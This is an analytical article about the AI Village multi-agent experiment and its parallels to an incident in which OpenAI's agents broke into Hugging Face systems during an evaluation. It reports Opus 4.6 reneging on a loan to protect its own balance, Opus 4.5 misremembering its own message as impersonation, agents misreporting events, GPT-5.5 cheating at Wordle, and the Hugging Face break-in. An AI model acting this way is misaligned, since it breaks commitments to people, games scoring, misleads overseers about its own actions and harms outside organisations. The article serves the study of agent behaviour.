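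The reason Opus 4.6 gave was that sending Ṁ5,150 "would gut my balance and directly contradict my goal". On its blog, Opus 4.5 presented the refusal as an AI holding firm under public pressure. Opus 4.5 also came to believe that someone had impersonated it, because it found a message in its own account asking for the money to go to Bayesian and did not remember writing it. GLM-5.2 accepted this explanation and treated the supposed impersonation as another attack.

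floomf2653 argues that nobody had impersonated Opus 4.5, which had sent the message the day before. It had later told two other users to email Opus 4.6 directly, but forgot to tell this one, so the old request was the last thing in that conversation. GLM-5.2 should have recognised the sort of mistake that the agents had corrected in Gemini. floomf2653 also thinks GLM-5.2 wrongly treated every request for repayment as malicious, including messages that came with gifts. One user sent Ṁ5,000 and asked Opus 4.6 to use it for the loan. Three agents later wrote in a draft post that the community had spontaneously repaired the damage from the theft.

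In floomf2653's view, GLM-5.2's warnings changed how Opus 4.6's notes described repayment, from an honest act to one it was being forced into. The timing supports this. On 6 August, Opus 4.6 considered selling at a loss to repay, and a day later it ruled out repayment. Its goal was the same throughout, so the goal alone cannot explain the change. But the theft and the losses on Sinner also came before the refusal, and Opus 4.6's own explanation cites its balance and goal, not pressure. Most likely, the goal gave it a reason to keep the money, and the new line in its memory made it ignore arguments for repaying.

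According to the agents' draft, the gifts raised its balance above Ṁ5,800, enough to cover the Ṁ5,150, so lack of money does not explain the refusal.

AI Digest blames the decision to take on a debt that the goal would make awkward to honour. But its machine-written profile also describes "a pressure campaign of impersonators", which is close to the version floomf2653 disputes. Someone who read only the profile would accept the agents' conclusion without seeing the time-stamped evidence against it.

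### Did the Village foreshadow the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. After OpenAI published its report on 26 August, AI Digest compared it with observations from the Village. The organisers argued that much of what surprised people had long been visible in the Village, and said they were less surprised than most.

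The two systems were very different. OpenAI ran about 1,200 copies of two models, mostly on separate tasks and without internet access or a permitted way to communicate. The Village ran one copy of each model and gave its agents the internet, a group chat, safeguards against hacking that were always on and the address of a human help desk. The organisers' parallels vary in strength:

| Behaviour in OpenAI's report | Example from the Village | How close the match is |
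|---|---|---|
| Agents organised themselves around a leader | Some models appoint themselves leader, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gives the most orders | Fairly close |
| Agents accepted doubtful goals from one another | Opus 4.7 immediately agreed to GPT-5.5's inadequate plan for training a leader | Close, though the plan was harmless |
| Agents tried to exploit the scoring | GPT-5.5 cheated at Wordle | Similar behaviour with far lower stakes |
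| Notes led to coordination | Agents wrote guides for future arrivals | Weak, because Village agents were allowed to communicate |
| Agents put the group's aims above their tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 pursued aims of their own | Poor, because neither abandoned its goal for the group's sake |
| Agents with impossible tasks took drastic action | None | The Village suggested the opposite |

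The argument is persuasive about how groups of agents behave. Anyone who had watched the Village had reason to expect that agents would choose leaders, divide up work and repeat one another's mistakes. This is useful because a researcher who tests models one at a time would not see these behaviors.

It is much weaker as a claim to have foreseen the incident. The organisers concede that they chose the examples with hindsight. Over more than a year, the Village produced so much odd behaviour that an observer could probably find a match for many different incidents. A list of expected behaviours published in June would have let readers count the wrong predictions as well as the right ones. The parallels also leave out what made the incident serious, since none involves a Village agent attacking an outside organisation.

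The missing example in the last row is the most interesting result. The organisers had asked their agents to reduce global poverty and suffering, and none overstepped its bounds while trying. The organisers suggest that this is because nobody rewards or selects Village agents for success, and the agents probably know it. If so, failure does not push them into "despair" that leads to misaligned behaviour.

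The organisers support the hypothesis with the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seems to struggle with any task, however easy, and entered something like despair. The example fits poorly because nobody in the Village rewarded or selected Gemini for success either, so by the same reasoning it should have stayed calm. The organisers could reply that Gemini finds being a long-running agent impossible in itself, but then the absence of rewards is not enough to protect an agent from despair.

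A simpler explanation is that Village goals offered no obvious shortcut. An agent asked to end poverty could not finish the task by breaking into a computer, because there was no hidden answer or scoring program to find. The agents could also make partial progress, as they did with their benefits screener, and count it as success. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by giving agents an impossible task with an automatic score, telling only some of them that the score affects nothing, and removing the shortcut for half of each group. The agents' safeguards would need to be the same in every group.

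### Opening the records to others

The organisers choose the goals, decide when to intervene and select which episodes to write about. They have been frank about the agents' failures, but they have an interest in showing that the Village can teach people something about AI. They also acknowledge that they cannot process all the data themselves.

In June 2026, the organisers made more than a year of AI Village records available on Hugging Face to researchers who apply for access. They update the data roughly every week. AI Digest's *Request access to the AI Village dataset* warns that agents misreport events and advises researchers to check agents' accounts against the screenshots.

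AI Digest has since offered grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying the data, held a hackathon and published a guest post on Gemini 2.5 Pro's "compounding misalignment". Binksmith suggests measuring how cooperation changes over time and which agents exaggerate their success most. Researchers could also count how often a false note remains after an agent rewrites its memory, and how often a screenshot or a message from a person leads the agent to remove it. Those counts would replace the invented percentages that people now have to use when reasoning about agents' memories.
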